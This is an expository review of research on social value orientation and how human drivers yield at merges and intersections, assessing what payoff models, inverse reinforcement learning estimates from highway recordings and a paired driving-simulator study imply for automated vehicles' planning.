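# Social value orientation and yielding in traffic: what studies of human drivers imply for courteous and assertive automated vehicles

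## What social value orientation measures and how it could explain yielding

Social value orientation (SVO) is the weight a person gives to another's outcome relative to their own. Social psychologists developed the idea from game experiments in the 1960s and express it as an angle: 0° is pure self-interest, 45° gives both people's outcomes equal weight, 90° is pure altruism, and a negative angle means wanting the other person to lose. For decades they studied it using points and small sums of money. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) brought it to recorded traffic in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimating the angles of drivers merging on a US highway.

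Social value orientation interested engineers because it might help an automated vehicle (AV), in which software makes the driving decisions, predict whether a human driver will give way. If one number per driver predicted this, the AV could go when the human driver was about to make room and hold back otherwise. But drivers also give way for reasons that have little to do with kindness. It may be obvious what the other car is about to do, or that car may already be moving into the gap. A driver may slow in the same way for any of these reasons, and much of the difficulty of the subject is telling them apart.

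### Two drivers and one piece of road

A car comes down a ramp towards a highway lane in which another car is travelling at about the same speed. If neither driver changes anything, both cars will reach the end of the ramp together. The driver already in the lane is the through driver, and the driver trying to enter it is the merging driver. Two drivers can face a similar problem at a four-way intersection if they arrive from different directions a second or so apart and have to cross each other's path. In both cases, at least one driver has to adjust. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) calls this a space-sharing conflict, meaning a situation in which an observer could reasonably conclude that two or more road users intend to be in the same place at the same time in the near future.

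This definition depends on what an observer thinks the road users intend, which makes it looser than the older one in road-safety research, where a conflict exists only if two road users will collide unless one of them changes course. Two cautious drivers who have both slowed early at an intersection may never be on a collision course, yet they still have to settle who crosses first. Under the looser definition, observers can disagree about whether there is a conflict. Markkula and colleagues give the example of a driver approaching a pedestrian who is looking at a phone. The driver sees an obvious conflict, the pedestrian has not noticed the car and sees none, and a bystander who thinks the pedestrian is about to stop is unsure. Software needs a firmer definition. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026), which deals with the testing of automated driving systems, counts a conflict whenever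 two vehicles approach the same location within a fixed time of each other. This is easy to compute but ignores intention.

Right of way, the priority that traffic law assigns, settles many of these conflicts before they begin, but not all. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021) observe in *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* that people at busy intersections often depart from the rules and improvise.

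An improvised encounter of this kind resembles the game of chicken. *Constructing quantum games from non-factorizable joint probabilities* (2007) retells the usual story, in which two drivers head straight at each other. Each would rather the other turned aside, but the worst outcome for both is that neither does. Being the only one to give way is therefore better than neither giving way, whereas in the better-known prisoner's dilemma a player does worst by cooperating when the other does not.

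For the merge, suppose giving way delays the through driver by 3 seconds, waiting for a later gap delays the merging driver by 8 seconds, and a collision is as bad as losing 100 seconds. The collision figure is far too low, but any large loss gives the same result. Each cell shows the through driver's outcome first and the merging driver's second.

| | Merging driver yields | Merging driver goes |
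|---|---|---|
| **Through driver goes** | 0, −8 | −100, −100 |
| **Through driver yields** | −5, −10 | −3, 0 |

In the two tolerable cells, exactly one driver goes, and neither driver gains by switching alone. Self-interest gives both drivers a reason to end up in one of those cells but no reason to prefer the same one. Yielding doesn't by itself prove goodwill, because even a perfectly selfish through driver will yield and lose 3 seconds rather than crash if convinced that the merging driver is coming regardless.

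The lower left cell differs from the textbook game, where a driver who swerves does better if the other driver swerves too. On the road, if both drivers stop, they still have to decide who goes, which Sarkar and colleagues call a deadlock.

Researchers who write planning software also often set out encounters as payoff tables. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the AV a choice between yielding and merging and the other vehicle a choice between yielding and accelerating. It limits the game to two players by having the AV interact only with its neighbours in the queue. The best choice in such a game depends on the payoffs. In an illustrative merge from *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), vehicle A scores 2 by yielding and 1 by accelerating if vehicle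 B merges early, and 5 by yielding and 3 by accelerating if B merges late. Vehicle A does better by yielding in both cases, so these payoffs create no dilemma. *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) builds its payoffs for a stop-sign intersection as a weighted sum of safety and obedience to the traffic rules. Neither part counts the time that the other driver loses by waiting, and SVO would add a term for it.

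### Measuring the angle

*Development of Prosocial, Individualistic, and Competitive Orientations* (Van Lange, Otten and colleagues, 1997) describes three kinds of people. Prosocial people try to increase the joint outcome and keep the shares equal; individualistic people focus on their own outcome; competitive people try to do better than the other person. In theory there are also altruistic people, who care only about the other person's outcome, but researchers hardly ever find them in experiments with strangers.

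Researchers classify a person's social value orientation by having them choose between ways of dividing points or money with a stranger. The ring measure, named for a circle of possible divisions, consists of 24 choices between two options. In one sample item on UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values*, option A gives the respondent $14.50 and takes $3.90 from the other person, while option B gives the respondent $13.00 and takes $7.00 from the other person. A respondent who picks B gives up $1.50 to make the other person lose another $3.10, which makes sense only for someone who wants a bigger lead.

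The triple dominance measure has nine items with three options each. In Van Lange and colleagues' example, the respondent can take 480 points and give the other person 80 (competitive), take 540 and give 280 (individualistic), or take 480 and give 480 (prosocial). A respondent who makes at least six choices of one kind gets that label, and anyone less consistent gets no label.

Both methods give coarse or unsteady results, and Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, designed the slider measure to replace them. It has six main items, each a line along which the respondent marks a preferred division. On the fifth item the respondent keeps some amount *x* between 50 and 100, and the other person receives 150 − *x*. At one end the respondent keeps 100 and leaves 50; in the middle both get 75; at the far end the respondent keeps 50 and the other gets 100.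 An individualist goes to the first end and an altruist to the last, while someone who likes equal shares stops in the middle. After six such choices the researcher averages what the respondent kept and what the respondent gave, and computes

SVO = arctan [(average to other − 50) / (average to self − 50)].

Subtracting 50 from each average moves the origin to the centre of the ring. Someone who keeps 85 and gives 68 on average has a ratio of 18 to 35, which gives an angle of about 27°.

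Murphy and colleagues matched angles to labels by calculating how a perfectly consistent person of each type would score. An altruist would score 61.39°, someone who maximises joint gain between 37.09° and 52.91°, an individualist between −7.82° and 7.82°, and a competitor −16.26°. The boundaries between types are halfway between neighbouring scores.

| Orientation | Aim | Idealised angle | Band on the slider measure |
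|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | The other's outcome | 90° | Above 57.15° |
| Prosocial | The joint outcome | 45° | 22.45° to 57.15° |
| Individualistic | Own outcome | 0° | −12.04° to 22.45° |
| Competitive | Own lead over the other | −45° | Below −12.04° |

The last two columns differ because the six slider items cover only part of the ring, so nobody can score 90° or −45°, however extreme their preferences.

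Schwarting and colleagues put the usual distribution at about 50% prosocial and 40% individualistic. The largest comparison found similar shares. In *Wherefore art thou competitors*, Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024) analysed slider answers from 8,021 people, mostly students, in 31 countries and regions, and classified 55.8% as prosocial, 41.6% as individualistic and 2.7% as competitive. Single samples can differ widely from these shares. In *Future of nature, our future*, 77% of the Polish participants and 83% of the Swedish ones were prosocial. A planner that assumed the same mix of drivers everywhere would therefore be using an unreliable estimate.

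Scores on the slider measure are fairly stable over time, which matters because an orientation that shifted from month to month would be of little use for predicting how people drive. When Murphy and colleagues tested 46 people twice, a week apart, the two sets of slider angles correlated at 0.92, compared with 0.60 for the ring measure in a nearly identical group. *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* (de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra, 2022) followed 495 people from a representative Dutch panel for six months, testing them monthly. Correlations between any two months' scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. Among the 230 people who gave usable answers all six times, the intraclass correlation was 0.78. This is roughly the share of the variation that lies between people rather than within the same person over time. A third of the sample had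 dropped out by the end, but their first scores were similar to those of the people who stayed.

The labels are less stable than the angles. About 12% of the Dutch respondents changed category from one month to the next, and people were more likely to change the closer they were to 22.45°, the boundary between individualistic and prosocial. A shift from 21° to 24° is small, but it changes a person's label from individualistic to prosocial.

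The choice of instrument also affects how people are classified. Liu and colleagues had triple dominance answers from the same people, and among those both measures could classify, the two labels agreed only 69.6% of the time. Corrected for chance, that is a kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. Over a third of the mismatches involved people whom only the triple dominance measure marked as competitive. It labeled 13.7% of those it could classify as competitors, about five times the slider's share. On four of the slider's six items, individualists and competitors have no separate options to choose, so the slider can barely detect a wish to beat the other person. This is a drawback for traffic research, where it would be useful to identify in advance drivers who close gaps out of spite.

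To test how well the angle predicts what people do, Murphy and colleagues had 100 people take the slider test and then play one anonymous round of the prisoner's dilemma for money. The correlation between angle and cooperation was 0.239, in line with earlier studies, so the angle accounted for about 6% of the variation in cooperation. Since that was in a simple game with clear payoffs, the angle is unlikely to predict behaviour much better in traffic at 100 kilometres an hour.

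### From an angle to a decision to yield

To bring SVO into a driving game, Schwarting and colleagues replaced a driver's own reward with a utility that also contains the other driver's:

U = cos(φ) · own reward + sin(φ) · other's reward,

where φ is the driver's SVO angle. At 0° the sine is zero and the other driver drops out. At 45° sine and cosine are equal. As φ rises between them, the other's delay weighs more and yielding becomes more likely.

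Assuming the merging driver will wait if the through driver keeps going, the through driver in the payoff table's merge has two safe options. Yielding gives the through driver −3 and the merging driver 0, so its utility for the through driver is −3 cos(φ). Going gives the through driver 0 and the merging driver −8, so its utility is −8 sin(φ). Yielding is better when 8 sin(φ) is greater than 3 cos(φ), that is, when tan(φ) is greater than 3/8, or φ is above about 21°.

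If yielding saves the merging driver only 4 seconds, perhaps because another gap is coming up behind, and everything else stays the same, the condition becomes tan(φ) > 3/4 and the threshold rises to about 37°. A through driver with an orientation of 30° yields in the first case, where the utility is −2.6 for yielding and −4.0 for going. In the second case, the same driver goes despite having the same orientation, because the utility of yielding is still −2.6 but the utility of going has risen to −2.0.

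*How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour* treats tan(φ) as the value of one point for the other person, counted in one's own points. If the points are seconds, a driver at 30° values a second of someone else's time at 0.58 seconds of their own. That driver would give up 3 seconds to save the other person 8, which are worth 4.6, but not to save them 4, which are worth only 2.3. At 8°, a common score on the slider, a driver would give up 3 seconds only if doing so saved the other person about 21.

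A slider score can't be used directly as φ in the formula, though, because people with quite different values of φ can get the same score. Suppose a respondent has a φ of 30° and answers all six items so as to maximise U. The best answer on each item is then at one end of the line, and the six answers together give a score of 37°. Anybody with a φ between about 23° and 45° gives the same answers, while anybody between 0° and about 22° scores near 8°. Two drivers at 25° and 44° would therefore get the same score, but only the one at 44° would give up 3 seconds to save somebody else 4. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues found that their respondents bunched near 8° and 35°, which fits this pattern, although people who simply like equal shares also score about 37°. The slider separates people who care about others from those who do not well enough, but it is much less useful for estimating how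 many seconds they would give up.

The formula also leaves out that preference for equal shares. Murphy and colleagues looked more closely at 79 prosocial people and found that 54% leaned towards equality and 45% towards the largest joint gain. A driver who prefers equal shares and has just let one car in might well feel that someone else should let in the next, but the formula treats each merge separately.

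This calculation assumes that the merging driver will wait. If the merging driver is coming regardless, the through driver must either lose 3 seconds or collide, and even a driver at 0° yields. SVO can therefore explain much less about yielding when the other driver has left only one safe option than when both options are safe.

### Styles of driving, and why one action does not reveal them

The same words are often used for a driver's orientation, which is a preference, and for their style, which is a pattern of behaviour on the road. A driver with a competitive style claims priority at the other driver's expense. One with a cooperative style goes or gives way as the situation requires, so that both drivers lose little. One with a yielding style gives way whatever the other driver does.

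Drivers can behave competitively without having a competitive orientation. An egoistic driver, at 0°, has no wish to see others lose but will still take priority whenever it is safe, which can look to other drivers much like wanting to win. Cooperation doesn't require generosity either, since, as Schwarting and colleagues note, two egoists may cooperate if both benefit.

Courteous driving means accepting a loss to spare another road user a larger one. Giving up 3 seconds to save somebody 8, or even 4, is courteous. Giving up 3 to save 2 leaves the two drivers worse off overall, so it isn't courteous, and only somebody with a social value orientation above 56° would want to do it.

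Driving is assertive if it takes available priority promptly and visibly without forcing another driver into an emergency reaction, and aggressive if it does force one. Sarkar and colleagues instead classify a driver who accelerates hard as assertive if the law gives that driver priority and aggressive if it does not. Their legal test is easier to apply from a recording, but it counts a driver with right of way as merely assertive even when that driver accelerates toward a car already halfway across the intersection. It seems better to classify driving by what the other driver has to do to stay safe.

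A single yield is weak evidence that a driver is courteous or prosocial, because an onlooker rarely knows the stakes. If the through driver loses 3 seconds by yielding and the merging driver saves 8, as in the worked example, a yield shows only that the through driver's angle is above 21°, and a refusal shows only that it is below. If the through driver is late and counts each lost second double, the threshold rises to 37°, as it would if the benefit to the merging driver were halved. A kind driver in a hurry may therefore act the same way as a less kind driver with time to spare.

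It can also be unclear whether one road user has noticed another. Sarkar and colleagues describe a pedestrian with right of way who keeps walking at a steady pace while a car turns towards the crosswalk. The pedestrian may not have seen the car, or may have seen it and be walking steadily on purpose, expecting the driver to notice and stop. Signals are no more reliable. Among the behaviours that Markkula and colleagues collected from earlier field research, drivers flash their headlights both to announce that they will go first and to let somebody else go.

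The same sequence of movements can mean different things depending on who had priority. A driver who waits and then proceeds has given up a right and taken it back if the law put that driver first, but may simply be obeying the law if it put the other driver first. Sarkar and colleagues therefore classify the whole exchange rather than the first move. They ask who had priority, what that driver did with it, and whether the driver changed anything once the other had acted. Changing in response to the other driver is contingent driving, and cooperative driving depends on it. For example, a through driver who slows for a merging car may be cooperative or may yield to everybody. The difference appears only if the merging car hesitates, because the cooperative driver then goes while the driver who yields to everybody keeps waiting.

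## Reading drivers' orientation from recorded merges on US Highway 101

A single yield reveals little about a driver's social value orientation (SVO), but the paths of two cars during a merge, which takes several seconds, reveal more. Schwarting and colleagues analysed 92 merges from an on-ramp into congested traffic on US Highway 101. The recordings came from Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM), a collection of vehicle paths that the US Federal Highway Administration publishes. They looked for the SVO angles that best explained how the drivers moved.

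None of these drivers took an SVO test. The researchers inferred the angles entirely from the movement of the cars, so what the angles mean depends on how they made that inference.

### From a path to an angle

Schwarting and colleagues first had to estimate what drivers want for themselves. A driver who slows down loses time but may gain comfort or a safer distance, and an onlooker can't see how much each of these matters to the driver. The researchers estimated it from the NGSIM recordings by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would make the observed behaviour the best choice. Real drivers do not always make the best choice, so the method only assumes that better actions are more likely:

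P(actions) ∝ exp(G),

where G is the driver's total utility over the period that the driver is planning for. If one course of action is worse than another by one unit of utility, it is about 37% as likely.

G also includes the other driver's reward, weighted by the SVO angle. Each driver's best plan therefore depends on what the other will do, which makes the merge a game. In some encounters the leader is obvious, such as at a four-way stop, where the first driver to arrive can choose and the next can respond. In a merge it is often unclear who leads, so Schwarting and colleagues modeled both drivers as choosing at once and looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither driver could improve on by changing only their own. Finding this pair by adjusting the two plans in turn until they stop changing may take too long for a moving car, so the researchers combined the drivers' planning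 problems into a single one that existing solvers can handle, and kept the safety constraints in it.

The solution contains a predicted path for each car, which depends on the angle. A through driver with a high angle brakes, while one near 0° keeps going. Schwarting and colleagues compared the paths predicted for different angles with the car's actual path, and treated an angle as more probable the closer the match. They updated the estimate throughout the encounter and used the latest one to predict what the driver would do next.

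They also tested the method on a simulated merge, in which they set the other driver's true angle to 80°, which is strongly altruistic. The estimate was vague and inaccurate while the two cars were still too far apart to affect each other. It converged quickly on the true value as the AV neared the end of its lane and the cars began to interact, then drifted away again after the merge. The method can therefore recover the angle of a driver who chooses by the formula, but only while the other car affects that driver's choices. The estimate would be more useful to an AV if it were reliable earlier, before the AV committed to seeking room from the driver.

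In a second simulation, an AV had to turn left across oncoming traffic. Two selfish cars did not yield, but a third, altruistic car slowed down, and the AV turned in front of it. This shows how an AV could use the estimates, but the researchers had decided in advance which cars were selfish.

### What the 92 merges showed

Schwarting and colleagues averaged the squared distances between the predicted and real positions. The table gives the results relative to a baseline without a game, in which each driver plans as if the other cars were moving obstacles that will stay in their lanes.

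| Prediction model | Relative squared position error |
|---|---|
| No game | 1.0 |
| Game, all drivers selfish | 0.947 |
| Game, best fixed angle for each encounter | 0.821 |
| Game, angle changing during the encounter | 0.753 |

The paper's headline 25% reduction in error compares the last row with the first. About 5 points of this come from modelling the merge as a game, even with selfish drivers. Compared with the selfish game, the changing angle reduces the error by about 20%. The errors are also squared, which makes the improvement look larger than it would in metres. The square root of 0.753 is 0.87, so in metres the error falls by about 13% from the baseline.

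The best fixed angle can differ from one encounter to the next. A model with one adjustable number per encounter will usually fit better than a model with none, even if the number has little to do with what it is named for. Schwarting and colleagues could have varied another quantity in the same way, such as the distance a driver likes to keep from other cars. Their table has no such comparison, so it shows that adjusting the model to each driver helps, but not that regard for others is the right thing to adjust.

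One merge shows how the estimated angle changes as drivers interact. The model treats two cars as players and 50 others as obstacles. At first the merging driver, who is trying to get in, and the through driver, who isn't leaving enough room, both have selfish estimates. A few seconds later the through driver drops back, the gap grows, and that driver's estimate becomes more prosocial. Once the merging car is in, the through driver closes the gap again and the estimate returns to selfish.

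The researchers also compared the two roles across the dataset and found that merging drivers were more likely to look competitive than non-merging drivers (P < 0.002). A difference of that size would rarely arise by chance, but it could still have causes other than a difference in social value orientation.

### Kindness, caution or the end of a lane

In that merge, the through driver seems to go from selfish to prosocial and back within seconds. People's scores on the psychological tests stay fairly stable for months, so whatever changed in the driver looks much more like a temporary state than a trait. The driver's feelings about the other person may not have changed. The driver may not have noticed the merging car at first, or may have been waiting for a moment when dropping back was easy.

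The angle may also mostly reflect how the car is already moving. A driver who has begun to drop back will probably still be dropping back half a second later, so if the estimate rises whenever the gap grows, it will help predict the next few positions whatever the driver's motive.

Researchers can easily mistake a driver's caution for kindness. In the payoff table for the merge in the previous section, the through driver loses 3 seconds by yielding, and a collision counts as losing 100. Suppose the merging driver will take a gap if there is one but may also push in without one. A completely selfish through driver should then yield once the chance of the other driver pushing in exceeds 3%, because 3% of 100 is 3. A researcher who assumed that the merging driver was sure to wait would conclude from the same yield that the through driver's angle was above 21°. Schwarting and colleagues' estimate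 has a similar weakness, because the candidates differ only in angle. If a driver likes more room than the learned rewards imply, or distrusts the car on the ramp, a higher angle may give the closest match.

The merging driver faces a different problem because the lane is about to end. Suppose the learned rewards imply that forcing a way in leaves the merging driver worse off by 1 second on balance, because of the hard acceleration and the tight gap, and the through driver worse off by 3. Only a driver with an angle below about −18° would do it, meaning one willing to accept a loss to make the other driver lose. But if the end of the lane makes waiting worse by 2 seconds than the learned rewards imply, forcing a way in becomes a net gain of 1 second, and an ordinary selfish driver at 0° will do it too. Inverse reinforcement learning may capture some of this urgency, but any it misses will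 make merging drivers look more competitive than they are.

The two groups are also mostly the same people, since nearly everyone driving along the highway came up a ramp earlier in the trip, and the drivers on the ramp will be through drivers a minute later. A difference between the groups is therefore much easier to explain by the drivers' role than by their disposition. Selection may add to the difference. The paper's conclusion describes the comparison group as "the drivers yielding to the merging car". If the researchers started from completed merges, they left out encounters in which the through driver never let the other car in, which would make the remaining through drivers look less competitive.

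*On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* (2020) sorts recorded merges into two groups by the social preferences of the drivers around the merging car, and reports that these preferences can affect the merging driver's decisions. A driver whom nobody lets in may have to push in. Anyone estimating that driver's orientation from this one merge would attribute to character what was partly a response to the surrounding drivers.

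### How much this matters for prediction

Schwarting and colleagues could reply that an AV needs good predictions, and that a number can improve predictions without measuring a trait. They assume only that the formula captures how drivers decide, not that drivers calculate utilities. They also suggest that an AV's own angle could change with the situation, so they don't treat the angle as fixed. On this reading, the angle summarises how accommodating a driver is being at the moment. Whether the driver is being kind or cautious matters little, because the gap opens either way.

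This is a good defence of the algorithm, and the table gives it some support, because the best fixed angle achieves about 65% of the improvement that the changing angle brings over the selfish game. Something about each encounter evidently persists throughout. It could be the driver's orientation, although a hurried or cautious driver is also likely to stay that way for the length of a merge.

But the reply does not cover all the researchers' claims about the angle. They also propose to estimate how SVO varies across whole populations from recorded movement, without laboratory tests, and in TU Delft's *Predicting people's driving personality* one of them, Daniela Rus, speaks of "modeling driving personalities". For these purposes, the angle has to measure a trait of the driver. A proper test would give drivers the slider measure and then record each of them in many merges, both as the merging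 driver and as the through driver. If the estimates agreed with the slider and with each other, that would be good evidence of a trait. The NGSIM study cannot provide this evidence because nobody tested the drivers.

If the angle were a trait, an AV could learn it once and reuse it when it met the same driver again, or start from the known shares of prosocial and individualistic people. If it is a state, the AV has to estimate it again in every encounter and allow for the estimate to change partway through. In the example merge, a second car that relied on the estimate that the through driver was prosocial would have moved over just as that driver was closing the gap.

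A lower position error also doesn't guarantee that a model predicts yielding well. The error is an average over whole paths, most of which may be uneventful, and Schwarting and colleagues' table does not show how often the model correctly predicted who would go first. *Comparing merging behaviors observed in naturalistic data* (2021) gives a reason to check this separately. In real traffic, drivers sometimes change lanes to leave space for a merging car. A state-of-the-art learned model failed to reproduce these courtesy lane changes, although it reproduced another pattern in the same recordings. The paper argues that the usual measures of fit do not show whether a model reproduces such behaviors.

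### Adding the driver's own goals

One way to avoid confusing caution with kindness is to estimate both. *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario Leveraging Social Psychology* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this for forced merges, in which a car has to join the highway before its ramp runs out. It describes each driver by one of four SVO categories and by the weights the driver puts on three personal goals: keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, saving time, and avoiding the effort of changing speed or lane. Altruists ignore their own goals, so they form a single type. The other three categories each have seven possible sets of weights, which makes 22 types in all. The AV starts by treating all types as equally likely. After each observation, it raises the probability of the types likely to have moved as the driver did and lowers the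 others.

In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, four cars are on the highway, all selfish by design. Three are programmed to consider only effort, so they keep a constant speed. The fourth, vehicle 2, is programmed to consider only its distance from the car ahead, and it changes lanes to get more room. The AV moves into the gap this opens. Li and colleagues write that the AV "successfully infers the cooperative intents" of vehicle 2 and two of the others, but vehicle 2 had no such intent, because it changed lanes for its own benefit and only happened to help the AV.

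The estimate was more accurate than this description of it. After one second, vehicle 2's true type was among those with the highest probability, and most of the other likely types also put their weight on distance or time. A rival controller, which sorted drivers only into leaders and followers, assigned equal probability to each for vehicle 2, slowed down and merged later than the AV. An AV can therefore make good use of a gap without knowing whether the other driver meant to be kind, but it should not expect vehicle 2 to make room again when vehicle 2's own lane is clear.

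Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction*, then tested a refined version on highD, drone recordings of German highways. They predicted 6,774 recorded paths with a mean error below 4 metres up to 9 seconds ahead. They did not compare the refined version with one that had the personal goals but no SVO, so it is unclear how much SVO contributed.

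They also put a virtual AV in place of each of the 75 cars in highD that merged from a ramp. It merged successfully every time, but the other cars repeated their recorded movements and could not react to it. In one case, a highway driver had changed lanes to help the original car in, and the virtual AV used the space this left. The test shows that the AV can recognise and use gaps that drivers opened for somebody else, but not whether they would have opened them for the AV.

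The same team's simulations suggest a way for an AV to find out. In one, the AV slows down and starts to merge behind a highway car without knowing whether its driver will yield. The driver, whom the researchers made altruistic, notices and brakes, so the AV speeds up and merges in front instead. Starting to move over created the interaction the AV needed to estimate the driver's type. A human driver might well find the same manoeuvre confusing.

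Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SocialDriveGen*, a system for generating traffic scenarios, argue that a single angle mixes up two kinds of driver. A selfish driver cares a lot about their own safety and comfort and little about other people's. A reckless driver cares little about either. Both may put the same relative weight on others and so have the same angle, but the reckless one is far more likely to dive into a tight gap. Tian and colleagues therefore add a second number, λ, to the formula:

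R = λ · [cos(φ) · own safety and comfort + sin(φ) · the other's safety and comfort] + own progress.

At φ = 0° and λ = 1, the driver is selfish but careful. Lowering λ makes safety and comfort matter less compared with getting where the driver wants to go.

The argument seems right, but it depends on separating progress from safety. In Schwarting and colleagues' formula, the driver's own reward covers both, and multiplying all of the utility by 0.3 would not change the driver's best choice. A reckless driver in this formula would have to be one whose own reward puts less weight on safety than the learned reward does. Such a driver looks more selfish than they are, or even competitive, just as a cautious driver looks kinder than they are.

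Tian and colleagues also object that drivers usually can't see what other drivers are trying to achieve, so a driver can realistically care about another's safety and comfort but not about a hidden goal. This is less convincing for merges, where anyone can see that a car on a ramp needs to get in, though not whether its driver is late for work. Tian and colleagues have not tested either point on real drivers' motives, since their system uses the two numbers to produce varied simulated traffic.

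### Cooperation and priority without regard for others

Drivers may also cooperate without any concern for each other. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Evidence and Quantification of Cooperation of Driving Agents in Mixed Traffic Flow*, looked for this in the NGSIM recordings of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. They treated cars and trucks as two groups and assumed that every driver only wants to go faster. Cars leave more room behind trucks than behind other cars, so mixing the two wastes space. If the groups sort themselves into different parts of the road, both can speed up. Chen and colleagues counted traffic as cooperative when at least one group moved faster than it would have in fully mixed traffic and the other was no slower.

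This was the case in 13.83% of the instances they examined. When it happened, the estimated saving averaged 15% of the width of the road. Relative to their numbers, trucks gained much more than cars, but the filtered data contained only 39 trucks and 1,401 cars, so this may not hold elsewhere. The 13.83% measures how the traffic as a whole arranges itself, not how often one driver gives way to another, and a driver can contribute to it just by looking for a faster lane.

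Chen and colleagues left out the two lanes nearest the ramps, partly because drivers there may change lanes to enter or leave the highway, not only to go faster. The same concern applies to the Highway 101 result, because the merging drivers were in this position. Chen and colleagues also had to remove by hand records in which vehicles appeared to collide or there were other obvious errors. Similar errors could distort an SVO estimate, which depends entirely on recorded positions.

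Other researchers have taken SVO from highways to intersections, and there the meaning of the angle can change completely. Tong, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Human-like Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection using Social Value Orientation*, studied recorded encounters at a T-junction without traffic lights. They define each driver's outcome as speed divided by distance to the conflict point, the place where the two paths meet. They then take as the driver's SVO the angle that makes the weighted sum of the two outcomes as large as possible:

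φ = arctan(other's outcome / own outcome).

At constant speed, distance divided by speed is the time that a car needs to reach the conflict point. The formula therefore amounts to

tan(φ) = own arrival time / other's arrival time.

A driver who is 4 seconds away when the other is 2 seconds away gets an angle of 63°, which leans towards altruism, while the other driver gets 27°. They would get these angles even if neither had seen the other. In the original theory, people have an orientation and choose actions to suit it. Here the calculation starts from the positions and speeds and finds the orientation they suit best.

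Tong and colleagues used this angle to train a driving program, penalising it whenever its angle differed from the one in the recording. They compared it with a program trained in the same way but with speed in place of the angle, and with one that directly imitated the recorded accelerations. The SVO program got the order of the two cars right in 16 of 17 test encounters (94%), compared with 13 (76%) for the speed program and 11 (65%) for the imitator. The SVO program was right in only 82% of the 215 training encounters, so the 94% is probably partly due to the small size of the test.

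Even so, it had the best score for order in both sets. The angle is above 45° when the other car is due to reach the conflict point first, and below 45° when it is due second. A program that learns to reproduce the recorded angles is therefore learning which car is ahead. At this junction, that predicted who would go first better than speed alone did.

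## Paired drivers in a merging simulator at Delft

To find out how much of a merge depends on the drivers and how much on their cars' positions, researchers would have to put different people in the same situation repeatedly. Recordings of real traffic don't allow this, because researchers can't change the distance between two cars or their speeds to see whether the same driver would still yield. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *Human Merging Behavior in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, add that cameras on helicopters and tall buildings record only positions, so researchers have to reconstruct the speeds and can't see how the drivers used the pedals. Instrumented cars record pedal use, but for only one of the two drivers.

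In earlier experiments, participants had reacted to videos or to a car with preset movements, which could not respond to them. Three researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands therefore ran a merging experiment in a two-person simulator, with a human driving each car.

### Nine pairs and eleven starting positions

Eighteen volunteers took part in nine fixed pairs. Each pair sat in the same room, separated by a curtain and wearing noise-cancelling headphones that played music. Each driver watched a screen that showed both cars from above, approaching a point where two lanes became one. Drivers controlled only their own car's speed, with gas and brake pedals. Neither car had right of way, and the program randomly mirrored each driver's view so that nobody always seemed to come from the same side.

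Every run began in a tunnel, where the participants could see both cars moving at constant speed but could not control them. In a pilot where participants saw only their own car in the tunnel, they accelerated as soon as they left it, before any interaction could begin. Participants took control once both cars had left the tunnel, and they reached the merge point an average of 4.9 seconds later. They were told to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision. The steering wheel vibrated if they strayed from that speed, and after a collision both participants had to wait 20 seconds, which was longer than a run.

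The experimenters varied the cars' starting speeds and the projected headway, which is the lead one car would have at the merge point if both kept their speed. Either both cars started at 10 metres per second, or one was 0.8 metres per second faster than the other. The projected headway was 0, 2 or 4 metres, and since the cars were 4.5 metres long, they would always collide unless a driver acted. Each pair drove 11 combinations of speed and headway ten times, making 990 runs across all pairs.

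### Who merged first

For each start, the table gives the result from the left driver's side. *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023), an earlier version of the same study, lists the collisions and the regression coefficients. The last column gives the result of applying those coefficients to each start.

| Left car's projected lead | Left car's extra speed | Collisions in 90 runs | Who went first | Estimated chance that left goes first |
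|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | −0.8 m/s | 1 | Left, always | Over 99% |
| 4 m | 0 | 2 | Left, always | 99% |
| 4 m | +0.8 m/s | 2 | Left, usually | 82% |
| 2 m | −0.8 m/s | 2 | Left, with one exception | 99% |
| 0 | −0.8 m/s | 3 | Left, usually | 92% |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | Right, slightly more often | 42% |
| 0 | +0.8 m/s | 4 | Right, usually | 5% |
| −2 m | +0.8 m/s | 2 | Right, always | Under 1% |
| −4 m | −0.8 m/s | 3 | Right, usually | 10% |
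| −4 m | 0 | 1 | Right, always | 1% |
| −4 m | +0.8 m/s | 3 | Right, always | Under 1% |

In six of the 11 starting conditions, position and speed almost completely determined which driver went first. Those conditions produced 529 merges without a collision, and in all but one of these merges, the driver who usually went first in that condition did so.

Extra speed made a driver less likely to go first because a faster car due at the merge point at the same time as a slower one has to start behind it. Over the five seconds of the approach, a difference of 0.8 metres per second adds up to 4 metres, so the faster driver came out of the tunnel about 4 metres behind. When the faster car also had a projected lead of 4 metres, the two came out level, and the faster one usually went first. Drivers seem to have let the car that was visibly ahead go first, and to have favoured the faster one when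 the cars were level.

The pairs differed mainly when neither car started with an advantage. In those even starts, the left driver's chance of going first, estimated by regression, ranged from 24% in pair 3 to 54% in pair 7. With a 4-metre lead at equal speed, the left driver's chance was 97% in pair 3 and 99% in pair 7. The estimates for the even start are rough because each pair drove it only ten times.

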